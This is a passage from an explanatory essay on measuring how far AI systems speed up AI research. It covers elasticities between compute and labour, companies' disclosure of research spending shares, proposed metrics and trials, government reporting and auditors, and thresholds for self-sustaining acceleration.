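**Models that change during the study.** A year-long trial will outlast several generations of agents. The experimenters could keep one old model available throughout as a reference, or convert each model's work into common units. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from earlier research that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth as much as 16–35% more copies of the same agent. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, one copy of the newer model would be worth anywhere from 11 to about 120 copies of the older one, so keeping the old model is the safer choice.

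An elasticity depends only on percentage changes, so a company could keep its chip and researcher counts secret by publishing every quantity relative to a baseline of 100. It could also replace project descriptions with broad categories. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's choice of projects and its scoring, or rely on an auditor who had seen both.

### Proposals for measurement and disclosure

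Cunningham and colleagues have published a wish list of data that they think companies could share. It includes growth in algorithmic efficiency, the division of research spending, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. They also ask each company for its total research spending and its own price index, because no existing index suits an industry in which chips quickly get cheaper but labour does not. In a July note on the work, METR (2026) said that companies had released a lot of useful data in the previous six months but could release much more. It called the link from better models to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain in the analysis.

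It would be especially useful to know what share of research spending goes to compute. Ho and Whitfill had to guess that it was 59–75%. If σ is 1 and companies minimise their costs, runaway progress requires r to be above 2.4 at the lower end of that range and above 4 at the upper end. A company could resolve this uncertainty by publishing its own share. The figures companies release now are often less useful. OpenAI announced in July that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, outsiders can't tell whether agents now use 1% of that compute or half of it.

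Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics, including how researchers divide their time, how companies divide their compute, and compute's share of research spending. Another metric would come from trials that compare the three types of labour in the missing dataset (people, AI systems and teams of both) on the same research tasks. They rate these trials as moderately feasible, since recruiting experts is expensive, and recommend deciding in advance how people and AI may interact. As they describe them, the trials don't vary compute, so they would show which type of labour does best under one set of conditions but wouldn't identify σ. Repeating the trials with a second compute budget would make it possible to estimate σ, at perhaps double the cost.

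They expect some companies to resist, because good results for human–AI teams could undermine the marketing of autonomous agents, and good results for agents alone could alarm the public. For compute use and spending shares, they suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, which could publish industry totals. Totals would protect secrets but hide the differences between companies, which are needed to estimate σ.

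Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standardised reports that divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for AI labour. They find that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI used inside companies for research or don't specify which indicators to report. They also suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies, as American nuclear and banking regulators do. Their co-authors on the later paper about an intelligence explosion include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI said it hoped its September report would establish a norm of public disclosure.

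*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) takes a different approach, borrowing the reproduction number from epidemiology. It proposes measuring how strongly AI feeds back into research, how well improvements carry over to successor models, how long a development cycle lasts, and how quickly progress gets harder. In its model, a company can enter a self-amplifying phase before any acceleration is visible. If that is right, waiting for a capability index to accelerate is a poor way to detect that phase early. But measuring the strength of the feedback requires much the same experiments as measuring the elasticities.

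One reader of Ho and Whitfill's essay doubted that these experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, and preferred to study what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as its difficulty in learning on the job. Such studies would help forecast which tasks AI takes over next. But they would not replace the experiments, because machine-learning papers often report the compute behind a result but hardly ever the hours of work or the failed attempts.

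*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises a more practical objection, that proposals for metrics rarely include the value at which a company should act. Anthropic, for example, reports several measures of its own automation without saying what level would make it impose limits. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration could supply a threshold, but the inputs are still too uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15% per index point assumes that efficiency grows threefold a year. With tenfold growth, the threshold would be about 7%, below their rough figure of 9% for recent models.
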